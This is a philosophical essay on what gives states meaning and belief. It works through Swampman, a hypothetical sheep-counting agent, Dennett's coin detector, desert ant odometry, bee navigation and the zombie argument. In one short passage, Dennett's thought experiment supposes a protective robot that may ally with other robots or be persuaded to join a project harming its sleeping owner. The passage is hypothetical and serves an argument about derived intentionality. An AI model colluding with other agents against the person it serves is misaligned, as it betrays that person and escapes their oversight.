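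The scrapyard agent has the same problem. A goat would move its counter as well as a sheep would. If the agent had descended from agents that farms kept because they saved sheep, we could call counting a goat an error. Without that history, its count might be about any animal of roughly that size. But the toad's prey detector does have a history, and Millikan and Neander still disagree about what its signal means. So this argument is a weaker reason to think that the scrapyard agent's state has no content than to think that its content is less definite.

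Millikan's view does allow such a machine's descendants to have content. Suppose an automatic process copies the scrapyard agent onto other farms because its flock survived. The copies exist because counting saved sheep, so their counts have a function. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, cites a biological parallel from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who discussed the first stegosaurus with fins on its back. Sober was inclined to say that if the fins arose by mutation and happened to cool the animal, they weren't an adaptation in that animal but were in later ones. By the same reasoning, n = 3 in the copies means that three sheep are out, but n = 3 in the original doesn't, even though all of them work the same way.

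### Whether an imaginary creature can refute a theory

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, argues that Swampman is no objection to a scientific theory. He compares him to XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. XYZ doesn't refute the discovery that water is H₂O, because it would only be fake water. Papineau says that scientists have similarly found that real representers share a history of selection, so Swampman would be a fake representer. He adds that this argument depends on Swampman being imaginary, because if the world were full of swamp creatures, scientists could not have found that all representers share this history.

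Papineau states the case against his own view fairly. If we know that a frog's signal means "insect there", we can predict both that the frog will shoot out its tongue and when it will catch something. These predictions depend on how the frog works now, not on its ancestors. Similarly, both the scrapyard agent's search and the built agent's will end successfully when n equals the number of sheep outside.

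The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that history doesn't explain representation the way being H₂O explains water. Being H₂O is water's underlying nature because it explains how water behaves, which being the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth doesn't. Schulte argues that what a representation does now depends on its present structure, which Swampman shares. Papineau answers that what unites a natural kind need not be internal to its members. He concedes that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

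History explains why an agent's counts and searches fit together, which its present structure does not. If selection spread the sheep counters across many farms, the fit is no accident, whereas in the scrapyard agent it is pure luck. This difference is real, but it concerns how the agent came to work, and someone could know all about it without learning anything new about what the agent will do.

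Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious fails, and offers a similar argument that doesn't need a fictitious creature. Such a case might resemble Sober's stegosaurus. Useful new traits do arise by mutation, and the first animal to have one is real. If the trait were a new way of detecting prey, Papineau could not dismiss the animal as fictitious, as he does Swampman, and would have to agree with Millikan that its first signals meant nothing.

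### Replacing history with present organization

Another response keeps the idea of purpose but bases it on the present. *Norms of Intentionality* suggests that Swampman's heart might have the purpose of pumping blood because pumping keeps him alive, which in turn keeps the heart pumping. This could give his thoughts a purpose too, but not the scrapyard agent's states, because the agent gets nothing from the sheep. For that, the agent would need to depend on its own success, for instance by running on fuel that a farmer supplies only while the flock survives.

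The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, has a version that covers both. He starts from the idea that a thing means whatever some process optimized it to reflect, and distinguishes two ways of understanding "optimized":

- historically, there was an actual process, such as evolution or a designer, that did the optimizing;
- structurally, the hypothesis that the thing is optimized for some end predicts its features well, whatever produced it.

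We can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming they are good ways to win. Demski says we can similarly understand Swampman's thoughts as optimized to match the world. On the structural reading, his thoughts therefore have meaning from the start, and so does the scrapyard agent's count.

The historical reading needn't exclude Swampman for long. Demski suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start improving his thoughts as he looked around, and would then be the process that optimized them. The scrapyard agent never improves anything. But if it had a sensor in the fold and corrected n whenever it differed from the sensor's reading, its count would have a history of optimization after the first correction.

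The structural reading has a cost, which Demski accepts. Somewhere in the universe, at some moment, drifting gas will form the shape "1+1=2", and on this reading the shape means something. Suppose that a patch of gas shows five characters, each equally likely to be any of 32 symbols. The chance of "1+1=2" is

1/32⁵ = 1/33,554,432.

There are 55 true sums of the form a + b = c with single-digit numbers. If the patch had to show one of these, each equally likely, the chance of this one would be 1/55, about 610,000 times higher than by luck. So the hypothesis of a true sum fits this patch very well. But among 33,554,432 such patches, we would expect about 55 true sums by luck, and the hypothesis would fail for nearly all the others. Demski thinks we have to be able to consider the patch by itself, though he isn't sure.

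James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted Demski to write this one, would exclude the gas because nothing in it produces the message for anything else to use. Swampman, by contrast, has systems that produce and use his states. The scrapyard agent has a simple version of this, with a gate that sets the count and a search that uses it. The message in the gas also wouldn't change if the facts were different.

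### Whether "best understood" needs someone to understand

In that earlier comment, Diacoumis had objected that Demski was changing the subject. Diacoumis argued that if Swampman's thoughts have meaning because describing them as optimized is useful, the account is Dennett's intentional stance again, and history no longer determines their content. Demski replied that his view was probably no longer teleosemantics as philosophers understand it, but that it kept the insight he cared about.

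How well a hypothesis predicts something doesn't depend on who is using it, as Dennett said about his Martians. But somebody has to choose what it should predict. With the gas, that choice determines the result, because the hypothesis succeeds for one patch and fails for the whole cloud. The choice matters less with the scrapyard agent, because its count follows the flock in almost any week of its working life.

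The choice matters more when we ask what the count, n, is about. The hypothesis that n is optimized to match signals from the gate predicts n better than the hypothesis about sheep, because n matches the signals even when a wolf has eaten a sheep, but the hypothesis about sheep explains the search better. To choose between them, we have to decide how much weight to give each kind of success, and Demski gives no rule for this. With a fixed rule, we wouldn't have to judge each case, but someone would still have to justify the rule.

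### The coin detector that went to Panama

Dennett's own example is a device that has a history and is then moved. He calls it a two-bitser, after the slang for an American quarter. It is the part of a drinks machine that accepts or rejects coins, and it goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also cause Q. Dennett says that Q counts as detecting a quarter, and as a mistake when a slug causes it, only because of the intentions of the device's makers, owners and users.

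Someone then installs the two-bitser in Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. The machine works as before, but now a quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a slug. Does its state still mean "US quarter here", or now "quarter-balboa here"?

Dennett agrees with Millikan that what the device's states mean depends on what it was selected for. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct detection, even if its counter still shows the 1,435,792 coins it accepted in America. If it reached Panama by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance there means nothing. But once someone notices how useful it is and puts it to work, its later states are about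 quarter-balboas.

### Selling the sheep agent to a goat farmer

Suppose the sheep agent's gate and search routine treat goats and sheep alike, and its owner sells it to a goat farmer while two sheep are still out on the hill. Nobody resets the counter. The next morning three goats go out, so n is 5.

The count of 5 is correct if it covers all the animals that have left and not come back. But the farmer bought the agent to keep track of goats, so by Dennett's rule the count has been about goats since the agent started work there, and it is wrong by two. The agent will spend the night looking for goats that don't exist. If the agent had fallen off a lorry and started working at the farmer's gate, its first count would have meant nothing. Its count would come to be about goats when the farmer saw that the goats were safe and decided to keep the agent.

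Dennett wouldn't let the farmer alone decide what the count means. He remarks that the franchise holder may be a fool, and that we often do better to judge what a thing is for by what it does well. The farmer couldn't make the agent count swallows just by saying that it did. On a farm with both goats and sheep, "goats" and "animals" might explain the agent's use equally well, and Dennett would say that there was then no fact about which it counted.

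If nobody designed or bought the agent, nobody can decide what its counts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions theories on which function depends on recent selection. These theories account for penguins' flippers, which no longer have the function of flight although selection favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Suppose a region changes from sheep to goats, and the automatic process goes on copying the agents whose animals survive. At first the counts are still about sheep, so they are wrong whenever goats go out. After enough springs in which saving goats has kept the design going, the counts are about goats, though no particular spring marks the change.

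### Whether our own intentionality is derived

When Dennett first raised the vending machine in a discussion, Jerry Fodor dismissed it as irrelevant because he thought artifacts, unlike people, have only derived intentionality. Suppose a man named Jones, without knowing it, goes to a planet with "schmorses", which only experts with special equipment can tell from horses, and sees one. Fodor and others hold that there is a fact about whether Jones mistakenly thinks he sees a horse or correctly thinks he sees a schmorse. Dennett holds that the same rules apply to Jones as to the vending machine.

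To support this, Dennett asks us to imagine that you want to see the 25th century, so you hibernate until 2401 inside a robot you built to protect you. While you sleep, it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may form alliances with other robots, or let one persuade it to join a project that harms you. If everything the robot seems to think has only derived intentionality, because you built it for your own purposes, then the same is true of us. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes, and natural selection did not build us to serve our own interests. He concludes that our intentionality is derived from natural selection, and that a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper.

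One objection is that this stretches the word "derived". The Stanford Encyclopedia defines original intentionality as intentionality that doesn't derive from other intentionality. Dennett himself says that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If so, our thoughts get their aboutness from a process that isn't about anything, so their intentionality is original by this definition. Neander can then consistently base content on selection and credit humans with original intentionality, a combination that baffled Demski.

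Dennett answers that we can't say what an organ is for, or why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping, unless we treat selection as responding to reasons. He thinks that discriminating between reasons in this way is enough to make selection's intentionality as real as ours. But we can explain the difference between pumping and thumping without appealing to reasons, since only pumping caused hearts to spread.

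Another commenter on Demski's post distinguishes original intentionality from intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. This distinction also weakens the comparison with the robot. The robot's intentionality may not be original, since you built it, but its maps and plans guide it while you sleep, whether or not anyone interprets them. The sheep agent's count also works without a reader, unlike a list on paper, which does nothing until someone reads it.

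Dennett's more important claim is that there are no deeper facts about what we mean. He imagines a tribe who call the explosive gas in their marshes "glug". They know no chemistry, and the only glug they have met is methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they are wrong, because nothing in their past or their present habits decides between "methane" and a broader class of gases. That is plausible, but the tribe could learn some chemistry and then choose what to mean by the word, whereas the sheep agent can't reconsider whether it is counting sheep or goats.

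Saul Kripke expresses the contrary intuition when he asks whether he doesn't know directly that he means addition by "plus". Dennett replies that if selection gave our thoughts their meaning, we have no special authority about what they mean. That conclusion doesn't follow from our having evolved, since evolution could have produced creatures that usually know what they mean. Others, including John Searle, look for the missing facts in conscious experience, which neither the two-bitser nor the sheep agent seems to have.

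## The ant that counts its steps, and what belief needs beyond tracking

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives in the Sahara and uses a running total of its movements to get home. Unlike Swampman or the scrapyard agent, it has an evolutionary history, so nobody can call its states meaningless for lack of one. This makes the ant useful for asking what else a state needs to be a belief.

The ant wanders in search of food over flat ground that often has no landmarks, then runs straight home instead of retracing its path. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, a review of research on these ants, mentions trips of up to 1,200 m. The ant gets its direction mainly from the sun's position and the pattern of polarized light in the sky. Until 2006, researchers were much less sure how it measured distance.

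### Ants on stilts

In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested an idea from 1904 that ants measure distance by their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a straight metal channel from the nest to a feeder. Then they caught the ants at the feeder, glued stilts made of pig bristles to the legs of one group, and cut the legs of another group to stumps.

The researchers then gave each ant some food and put it in a second channel, parallel to the first. A homing ant walks steadily until it has covered the distance it expects, then makes a U-turn and paces back and forth, looking for the nest. The researchers recorded the centre of this search. They then returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again the next time they came to the feeder, after walking there on their altered legs. The table gives the median distance for each group of 25 ants.

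| Legs | First test: altered at the feeder | Second test: altered before setting out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | not applicable |

The second test shows that the operation hadn't spoiled the ants' ability to find their way. They went wrong only when their steps home differed in length from their steps out.

A normal stride was 13.0 mm, so the walk to the feeder took about 770 strides. That many strides would cover about 11.4 m on stilts, at 14.8 mm each, and 6.6 m on stumps, at 8.6 mm each. The ants on stumps walked fairly close to the predicted distance, but the ants on stilts walked much further than predicted. Faster ants take longer strides, and Wittlinger and colleagues raised their own prediction for stilts to 14.25 m by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 m per second. But the ants on stilts averaged only 0.29 m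 per second, so the correction is doubtful. The experiment supports the claim that ants use their steps more strongly than the claim that they use nothing else.

The other explanations fit the evidence less well. If the ants measured distance by time, those on stilts should have stopped early. Normal ants walked at 0.31 m per second, so they would need about 32 seconds to cover 10 m, but an ant on stilts would cover only 9.4 m in that time. The ants can't be going by effort either, because they judge distance accurately whatever load they carry. They can also judge distance in complete darkness, so they don't need to see the ground moving past, although they can use that cue. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes a second odometer that relies on it, alongside the one that counts strides.

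Wittlinger and colleagues add that the ants probably don't literally count. Something in the ant may build up with each stride, as water builds up in a tank. The ant on stilts is still in much the same position as the sheep agent whose last two sheep squeezed in together. The ant's total is correct if it is about strides and wrong if it is about distance.

### Adding up a journey

In the channel, the ant only had to walk back as far as it had walked out. On open ground it also has to allow for its turns. It does this by path integration, which sailors call dead reckoning. The method treats each stretch of the journey as a vector, a quantity with a length and a direction, and keeps a running sum. A stretch of d metres on a compass bearing θ adds d sin θ to the distance east of the nest and d cos θ to the distance north of it.

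Suppose that an ant walks 50 m north, 30 m east and then 10 m south.

| Stretch | Added to east | Added to north | Position so far (east, north) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m north | 0 | 50 | (0, 50) |
| 30 m east | 30 | 0 | (30, 50) |
| 10 m south | 0 | −10 | (30, 40) |

The ant has walked 90 m, but the nest is only

√(30² + 40²) = 50 m

away, in a direction about 37° west of south. This distance and direction make up its home vector. As the ant walks home, each stride reduces the vector, and when the vector reaches zero the ant should be at the nest. An ant's brain need not store the vector as distances east and north. It could store a direction and a length, or use some other format that gives the same result.

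The sheep agent's count is a simpler sum of the same kind. It has only one dimension, and each sheep adds 1 or −1. The agent stops searching when its count reaches zero, whereas the ant starts searching when its sum reaches zero if it hasn't found the nest.

The ant has to combine the number of strides it has taken with the direction it was facing during them to work out where home is. It can then follow a route that it may never have walked before. The bare agent doesn't combine information, and it never uses its count to decide where to look.

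### Stand-ins and relays

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks path integration shows that insects compute with symbols. In *Learning and Representation* (2017), he argues that the brain must store the sum of earlier movements in a form to which it can add the latest one. The sum also mustn't shrink as time passes, or the brain would represent a resting ant as getting closer to home. Similarly, if the sheep agent's counter lost one unit every hour, it would represent sheep as coming home when none had moved.

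On Gallistel's account, something in the brain stands in for the ant's position, and operations on the stand-in match what happens to the real position. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, breaks the account down into three conditions:

- the inner system has the same abstract structure as the outer one, at least in part;
- causal influence from the outer system keeps the two matched;
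- the inner system guides behaviour towards the outer one.

The sheep agent meets all three. Adding one to n corresponds to a sheep going out, the gate keeps the two in step, and n controls the search.

Gallistel (2011), in *Prelinguistic Thought*, says he has never heard of a proposal for a machine that could do path integration without symbols for position and movement. But he also counts patterns of activity in neural network models as symbols, because they refer to positions and the network uses them to produce further patterns. If "symbol" covers this much, it is hard to see what a machine without symbols would look like. He also holds that the brain must have a memory that it can write to and read from, like a computer's. This is a bolder claim, and many neuroscientists think instead that brains store what they learn in the strengths of connections between cells.

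The philosopher William Ramsey worries that scientists call too many things representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that the word often means little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. He asks what a state must do in a system for it to be useful to call it a representation. In one of his examples, described by Ward (2026) in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the immune system reacts reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say that its job is to represent them. Ramsey thinks a brain cell that fires whenever a certain thing is present is also just a "relay switch", which passes an effect along. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, concludes that calling such cells representations doesn't help us understand the systems that contain them. On his view, the toad's prey detector would seem to be a relay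 too.

This objection is hard to apply to the ant's home vector. According to Morgan, Ramsey accepts that Gallistel's theories of insect navigation involve genuine representations, because they describe an inner model that the insect uses in place of the outer world. The same reasoning seems to apply to n. The signal from the gate is a relay, but the counter holds the result of many signals and matches the size of the flock as it grows and shrinks.

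Morgan argues that the distinction between relays and models disappears when we try to spell it out. In a fuel gauge, for example, the fuel level causes each position of the needle, as in a relay, but the order of the positions also matches the order of the levels, as in a model. He adds that even plants contain inner models in this sense, so having one is not enough for having a mind. He thinks the models that interest psychologists seem special because they can work when the things they model are absent, as in memory and imagination.

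*Representation Re-construed* defends the practice that Ramsey criticises. It suggests that scientists call such detectors representations only in systems that they think of as organisms. This would include the toad and the ant but exclude the firing pin of a gun, another of Ramsey's examples of a relay. But whether n represented anything would then depend on whether we thought of the sheep agent as an organism. The suggestion may fairly describe how scientists talk, but it is open to Searle's complaint that having a mind shouldn't depend on the beholder.

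### Getting something right

The philosopher Tyler Burge sets a higher standard than Gallistel does. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he says the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". He thinks theories based on information or biological function miss this difference, because biological functions concern practical success. An animal might do well by fleeing from every shadow, even if most shadows are harmless.

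Burge holds that a system that perceives must have perceptual constancies, which are capacities to perceive something as having the same size, shape or colour while its effect on the senses changes. A sheep walking away casts a smaller and smaller image in the eye but doesn't look as if it is shrinking. The toad's brain has something like this capacity, since some of its cells respond to an object's real size at different distances.

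The ant's odometer also gives a constant result from varying input, within limits. It allows for the longer strides ants take when they run faster, but not for stilts. Illusions can defeat human constancies too, so this failure alone doesn't disqualify the ant. A more serious problem is that the odometer measures the ant's own movement. For Burge, perception must attribute properties to things in the environment, so he would probably say that path integration alone is not perception, even if the ant's vision is. The sheep agent fails more clearly, because its gate responds only to a push.

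Constancy may not mark a sharp boundary. A thermostat that corrected its reading for the warmth of its own casing would also produce the same reading from different stimulation. Either way, perception is not enough for belief. People believe many things they have only heard about, and Burge requires more for belief than for perception. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, complains that Burge ties belief to general abilities for logical reasoning.

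### Keeping track of what is absent

While the ant is out looking for food, it can't see, smell or touch its nest. Brian Cantwell Smith thinks representation begins in this kind of situation. Drossbucket describes two imaginary worlds that Smith uses to explain why. One consists entirely of gears that turn together without slipping. Nothing there ever loses contact with anything else, so there is no need for one thing to stand in for another. In the other, particles drift in a void without affecting each other, so nothing could keep track of anything. Our world lies in between, with enough slack for an ant to leave its nest and enough regularity for it to keep track of where the nest is.

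For Smith, full intentionality takes more than keeping track of something until contact returns. A commenter on Drossbucket's post suggests the example of someone who sees fish in a stream, goes away to fetch bait and a net, asks a friend to get a pan ready, and then comes back. Each step makes sense only because there are fish in the stream, but none is a response to seeing fish at that moment.

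Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, similarly distinguish cued from detached representations. A cued representation is prompted by something in the present situation, as when a chicken takes a shape in the sky for a hawk. A cat waiting at a mouse-hole also has one, since the mouse prompted it and is still part of the situation. A detached representation can occur without its object being there to prompt it. For example, a rat in one part of a maze can represent the food's location in another part. A chimpanzee goes further when it leaves a termite hill to make a stick for catching termites, because it represents a stick that doesn't exist yet.

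It is unclear whether the sheep agent's count is a detached representation. The agent uses the count when the sheep are out of sight, which suggests that it is. But Brinck and Gärdenfors also say that a subject generates detached representations by itself, and the agent, like the cat, doesn't do this, since n is 3 only because three sheep pushed through the gate. The ant's home vector is a better candidate, because the ant works out a direction that no single cue gave it. But the vector also depends on what the ant has just done. An ant would have a more clearly detached representation if, while resting in the nest, it could consider how far it would have to walk home from a place it might visit tomorrow.

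*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* points out that a state can be free of a fixed link between stimulus and response without being detached in this sense. For example, seeing a slug prompts a gardener's representation of it, but the gardener may then pick the slug up, put down a trap or do nothing.

Brinck and Gärdenfors call all of an animal's detached representations together its inner world. An animal with an inner world can try out actions in its head before risking them. But to plan, it must also know where it is. In their example, Liz Taylor has a dentist's appointment at noon on the 1st of April. To keep it, she must know about the appointment, and also that she is Liz Taylor and that today is the 1st of April. The ant's home vector includes some of this information, because it gives the way home from the ant's current position.

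### Describing and directing

A state may represent the world and still fall short of belief because its description isn't separate from a command. Ruth Millikan calls states that both describe the world and direct action pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen makes her food call, for instance, she tells her chicks both that there is food here and that they should come and eat it.

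The sheep agent's count may be such a state. At dusk, n = 3 amounts to both "three sheep are out" and "bring three sheep in", and nothing in the agent separates the two. A human shepherd can believe that three sheep are out and leave them there, because the belief leads to a search only if the shepherd also wants the sheep home.

On the directing side, Ward proposes that a state represents something to be done only if it can help bring about the same outcome through different behaviour as conditions change. A state that reliably brings about just one behaviour is only a trigger. A heart's contraction, for example, sends oxygen round the body, but it isn't an instruction to carry oxygen. The agent's count always starts the same search, which makes it look like a trigger. If the agent could also whistle, send a dog or open another gate, depending on where the sheep were, n would more plausibly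 mean "bring three sheep in".

### Being cut off from inference

In 1978, Stephen Stich described states that carry information but are too isolated to be beliefs. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule of grammar that the speaker has never put into words. The speaker also believes that if this rule holds, a certain linguist is wrong. If the stored rule were a belief, the speaker would tend to conclude that the linguist is wrong, but no such thought occurs to them. The stored rule helps them understand sentences and does little else. Stich also noted that people have no conscious access to such states, whereas they usually do have access to their beliefs.

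The bare agent's count is isolated in the same way, since it never combines with anything. The ant's case is less clear, but the honeybee offers better evidence of inference. Gallistel describes experiments in which researchers moved a hive overnight to a place that looked like the old one but faced a different way. The old site had a field boundary running east to west, and the new site had a similar one running north to south. The next morning was overcast, so the bees couldn't see the sun. They flew along the new boundary and found food where they expected it.

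Back in the hive, the bees danced to show the others where the food was. A bee's dance gives the direction of food relative to the sun, so the dancers had to work out where the sun was. They inferred its position from the boundary and what they had learned about the sun's path, and they got it wrong. The other bees made the same mistake in interpreting the dance, so they also flew along the boundary and reached the food despite the error. Gallistel calls this a false belief. The best evidence of the mistake is the dance, which pointed in the wrong direction relative to the real sun.

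In another experiment that Gallistel reports, bees that knew one feeding place watched a dance about a second. When they later found the first place empty, some flew directly from there to the second, which they had never visited. To do this, they had to combine a location learned by flying with one learned from the dance. They did it only when the angle between the directions from the hive to the two places was small enough.

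This may not extend to ants. Wehner (2003), who later worked on the stilts experiment, argues that a desert ant's navigation evolved to solve the particular problems it meets while foraging. He thinks the ant relies on knowing what to do in certain contexts rather than on one map that covers everything. A set of such routines could bring an ant home efficiently without letting it draw new conclusions from what it stores.

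### Recombining thoughts

Gareth Evans proposed a requirement he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that Dolly is lame must also be able to think that Dolly is hungry, or that Molly is lame, provided they can think about hunger and about Molly at all. On his view, a thought has parts, and understanding a part means being able to use it in other thoughts. The bare agent fails this requirement completely, because it can register that three sheep are out but not that three goats are out or that three sheep are ill.

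Taken strictly, the constraint requires a thinker to be able to combine every idea it has with every other. A bee may be able to represent nectar as 200 m north of the hive and pollen as 300 m west, and also represent them with the two locations swapped, but there is no reason to think it can combine all its ideas this way. Peter Carruthers argues that a thinker needs to be able to recombine only some of its ideas, and he doubts that even people meet the strict version.

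Carruthers holds that some insects, particularly bees, really have beliefs and desires. He requires that states carrying information be separate from states setting goals, and that the two combine to produce action. A bee can use information about the location of a flower patch to fly there, to fly home and to dance. The same information serves different goals, so it isn't tied to one command the way n is. This requirement is weaker than Evans's, but it still excludes the bare agent and most detectors.

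### Thinking about one's own beliefs

Donald Davidson claimed that a believer must have the concept of belief, which would exclude bees however flexible their behavior is. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find none, you are surprised. Davidson thought this means realizing that what you believed was false, which only someone who knew what a belief was could do.

The sheep agent with a sensor in the fold suggests a reply, because it can detect that its numbers conflict and change one without thinking of any of them as a belief. A person who reaches for a missing coin may likewise stop believing it is in their pocket without thinking about that belief. Davidson could say this isn't surprise in his sense, but then we would need another reason to think belief requires surprise.

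Gozzano (2007), in *The Beliefs of Mute Animals*, explains that Davidson also required believers to have a network of concepts. Gozzano thinks this requirement is too strong. Someone looking at two red patches can believe that the left one is darker without having a concept for either shade. He instead ties belief to the ability to tell things apart and to make mistakes of the right kind.

Gozzano distinguishes the mistakes of a water gauge from those of the dog that barks up the wrong tree. If the gauge gives a false reading, something in it is broken and we have to fix it. The dog's eyes and brain work properly, and it only needs more information. The sheep agent falls between the two. After a wolf has eaten a sheep, n can be wrong even though every part of the agent works as designed. But the bare agent can't take in the information that would correct n, so we have to reset the counter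 by hand.

### Upgrading the sheep agent

We can now add these capacities to the sheep agent one at a time and ask at each step who would accept that it believes three sheep are out. Some of the answers are extrapolations, because several of these authors wrote about representation or animals, not devices like this one.

1. The bare agent counts and searches. McCarthy would say that it has beliefs, as he did of the thermostat. Gallistel would call n a representation, and since he speaks freely of false beliefs in bees, he might call it a belief too. For Smith it is at most an early form of representation.

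2. The agent uses the count for several purposes. It works out how much hay to put in the fold, decides whether to leave the gate open, and stays in when there is a storm. The reading n = 3 no longer means "go and search", so it describes without directing. It now has one important feature of a belief on Millikan's view, though Stich and Carruthers would still ask what the agent can infer from it.

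3. The agent gets a sensor in the fold and a rule for correcting n when the numbers don't add up. More information can now put its mistakes right, so they are more like the dog's than the gauge's. Gozzano would have some reason to credit it with a simple belief, if it could also respond differently to the same sheep presented in different ways.

4. The agent draws conclusions. From three sheep out and a flock of twenty, it infers that seventeen are in. If it hears a wolf on the north slope and knows that sheep are there, it searches there first, unless the path is too dangerous. The count is no longer isolated, so it escapes half of Stich's objection, though he could still point out that the agent has no conscious access to it. Carruthers would probably grant belief here, since separate information and goals now combine to produce action. Dretske would also ask whether the agent had acquired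 any of this by learning.

5. The agent recognises individual sheep and keeps facts about each. With names for 20 sheep and 10 properties, it can form 20 × 10 = 200 different descriptions, including many that it has never had a reason to use. This gives it the kind of structure that Evans required. But a spreadsheet has that structure too, and Evans wanted a thinker who understands what it is for any sheep to be lame. The ability to recombine is therefore better as a necessary condition than as a sufficient one.

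6. The agent plans with sheep that haven't gone anywhere. On a winter morning it works out what would happen if it let the flock out in the snow, and keeps the gate shut. It now has an inner world in Brinck and Gärdenfors's sense. For full intentionality they would also want it to represent itself in situations other than its present one.

7. A camera lets the agent recognise a sheep near or far, in sun or shade, and from any side. If this involves genuine constancies, Burge could accept that the agent perceives sheep. Together with the reasoning from the fourth step, it might also satisfy his requirements for belief.

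8. The agent can talk with the shepherd about who was wrong. It can say that it thought three sheep were out, that the gate had misled it, and that the shepherd still thinks so. If it really understands what it is saying, Davidson would accept that it has beliefs.

The order is partly arbitrary. We could install the camera first, and a creature might plan well without recognising individual sheep. But the second, third and fourth steps seem to matter most to whether "belief" is a useful word for n. The bare agent follows a simple rule, and talk of belief adds nothing to it. Once the same count affects the hay, the gate and the search route, no rule that simple covers everything the agent does. Saying that it believes three sheep are out then describes many of its actions at once, and lets us predict what it would do if given a new goal.

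By this measure the desert ant goes slightly beyond the bare agent. It combines direction with distance, can use the stored sum both to get home and to return to a place where it found food, and has two ways of measuring how far it has walked. But an ant on stilts that has overshot its nest by 5 m doesn't seem to work out that its legs have changed. It paces back and forth near where its home vector reached zero. The bees that misread the field boundary are better candidates for belief, because what they had learned about the sun led them to a new, though false, conclusion.

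## An unconscious duplicate, and whether meaning needs experience

We could give the sheep agent the ability to make inferences, see through a camera and hold a conversation, and still not know whether it felt anything. Some philosophers think that if it felt nothing, its states would mean nothing either. One of them is Richard Yetter Chappell, the commenter whose doubts led Yudkowsky to describe the agent. He argued that a zombie couldn't mean anything. A zombie here is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would talk about sheep and write philosophy just as the person does.

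### Chappell's argument

Chappell's example was the sentence "Grass is green". When he writes it, he pictures green blades of grass and thinks that the world is like that. His zombie twin would write the same words, but it would have no picture in its mind's eye, so it couldn't intend the words to convey that the world is "like that". The argument runs as follows:

1. A zombie twin of a person is possible, at least in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
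2. The twin shares all the person's physical and functional states, including those that track things and guide behaviour.
3. To mean something is to intend one's words or thoughts to present the world as being a certain way, and this takes experience.
4. The twin has no experience, so it means nothing.
5. Therefore, meaning is something more than physical and functional states.

If this is right, tracking and use can't make the agent's count meaningful in the stronger sense, however many upgrades we add.

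The third premise is the hardest to defend. A picture of a green lawn fits "grass is green", "the lawn is flat" and "it is summer" equally well, so something besides the picture must determine which of these Chappell means. People with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images, can still mean that grass is green. Chappell can answer that thoughts have a feel of their own, apart from any images. In the comments on his blog post *Zombie Rationality* (2008), he wrote that the feel of his thoughts seems to be part of what makes them about something. He didn't expect committed materialists to agree, but aimed to show that people who already accept epiphenomenalism can consistently say this.

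In the same post, Chappell used the term "z-belief" for the functional part of a belief, which a zombie would share. He argued that z-beliefs can't fully determine what a person believes. Suppose two shepherds are physically identical, but one experiences blue where the other experiences red. Both say "the ewe with the red mark is out". Their z-beliefs are the same, but according to Chappell their beliefs differ. Their beliefs about how the mark looks may differ, but both shepherds will search for the same ewe, and both will be right if she is on the hill. The example gives no reason to think that their beliefs that three sheep are out differ, since those beliefs aren't about how anything looks.

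### A bedrock notion and a fuzzy cat

Another commenter in the *Causal Reference* thread asked what would be different if our thoughts were meaningful on Monday and meaningless on Tuesday. Chappell replied that without thoughts there would be nobody to notice anything. He held that we know our thoughts directly and need causal connections only to put us in contact with the world beyond our minds. Someone then asked him to say, without using the words "thinking" or "computing", what brains fail to do. He answered that thinking is probably a basic concept, which we can't define without using other words for the mental.

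The commenter objected that anyone could protect a favourite concept this way. We can imagine a cat that has soft fur but isn't fuzzy, so by the same reasoning fuzziness would be non-physical. Chappell answered that this shows only that being fuzzy and having fur are different properties. Fuzziness could still depend on other physical facts, and if we hold all of those fixed, the cat has to be fuzzy. The commenter claimed to be able to imagine a "fuzz-zombie" anyway, then conceded that the idea was incoherent and that people can imagine incoherent things.

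That concession counts against zombies too, because contradictions can be hard to see. It is easy to picture a village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, but he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Years earlier, in *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky had argued to Chappell that failing to see a contradiction is very different from there not being one. In the later thread, Chappell replied that even most philosophers who think zombies are impossible find the concept coherent.

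The cat is a poor parallel for experience, because we can see how the arrangement of its hairs makes it fuzzy, but nobody can yet see in the same way how an arrangement of neurons produces a feeling. It is a better parallel for meaning. If we hold fixed everything physical about a shepherd, including a lifetime of dealing with sheep, it isn't obvious that we can imagine the shepherd's word "sheep" not being about sheep. We can easily imagine removing the feeling, and the dispute is over whether the meaning would go too.

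### If experience doesn't move the lips

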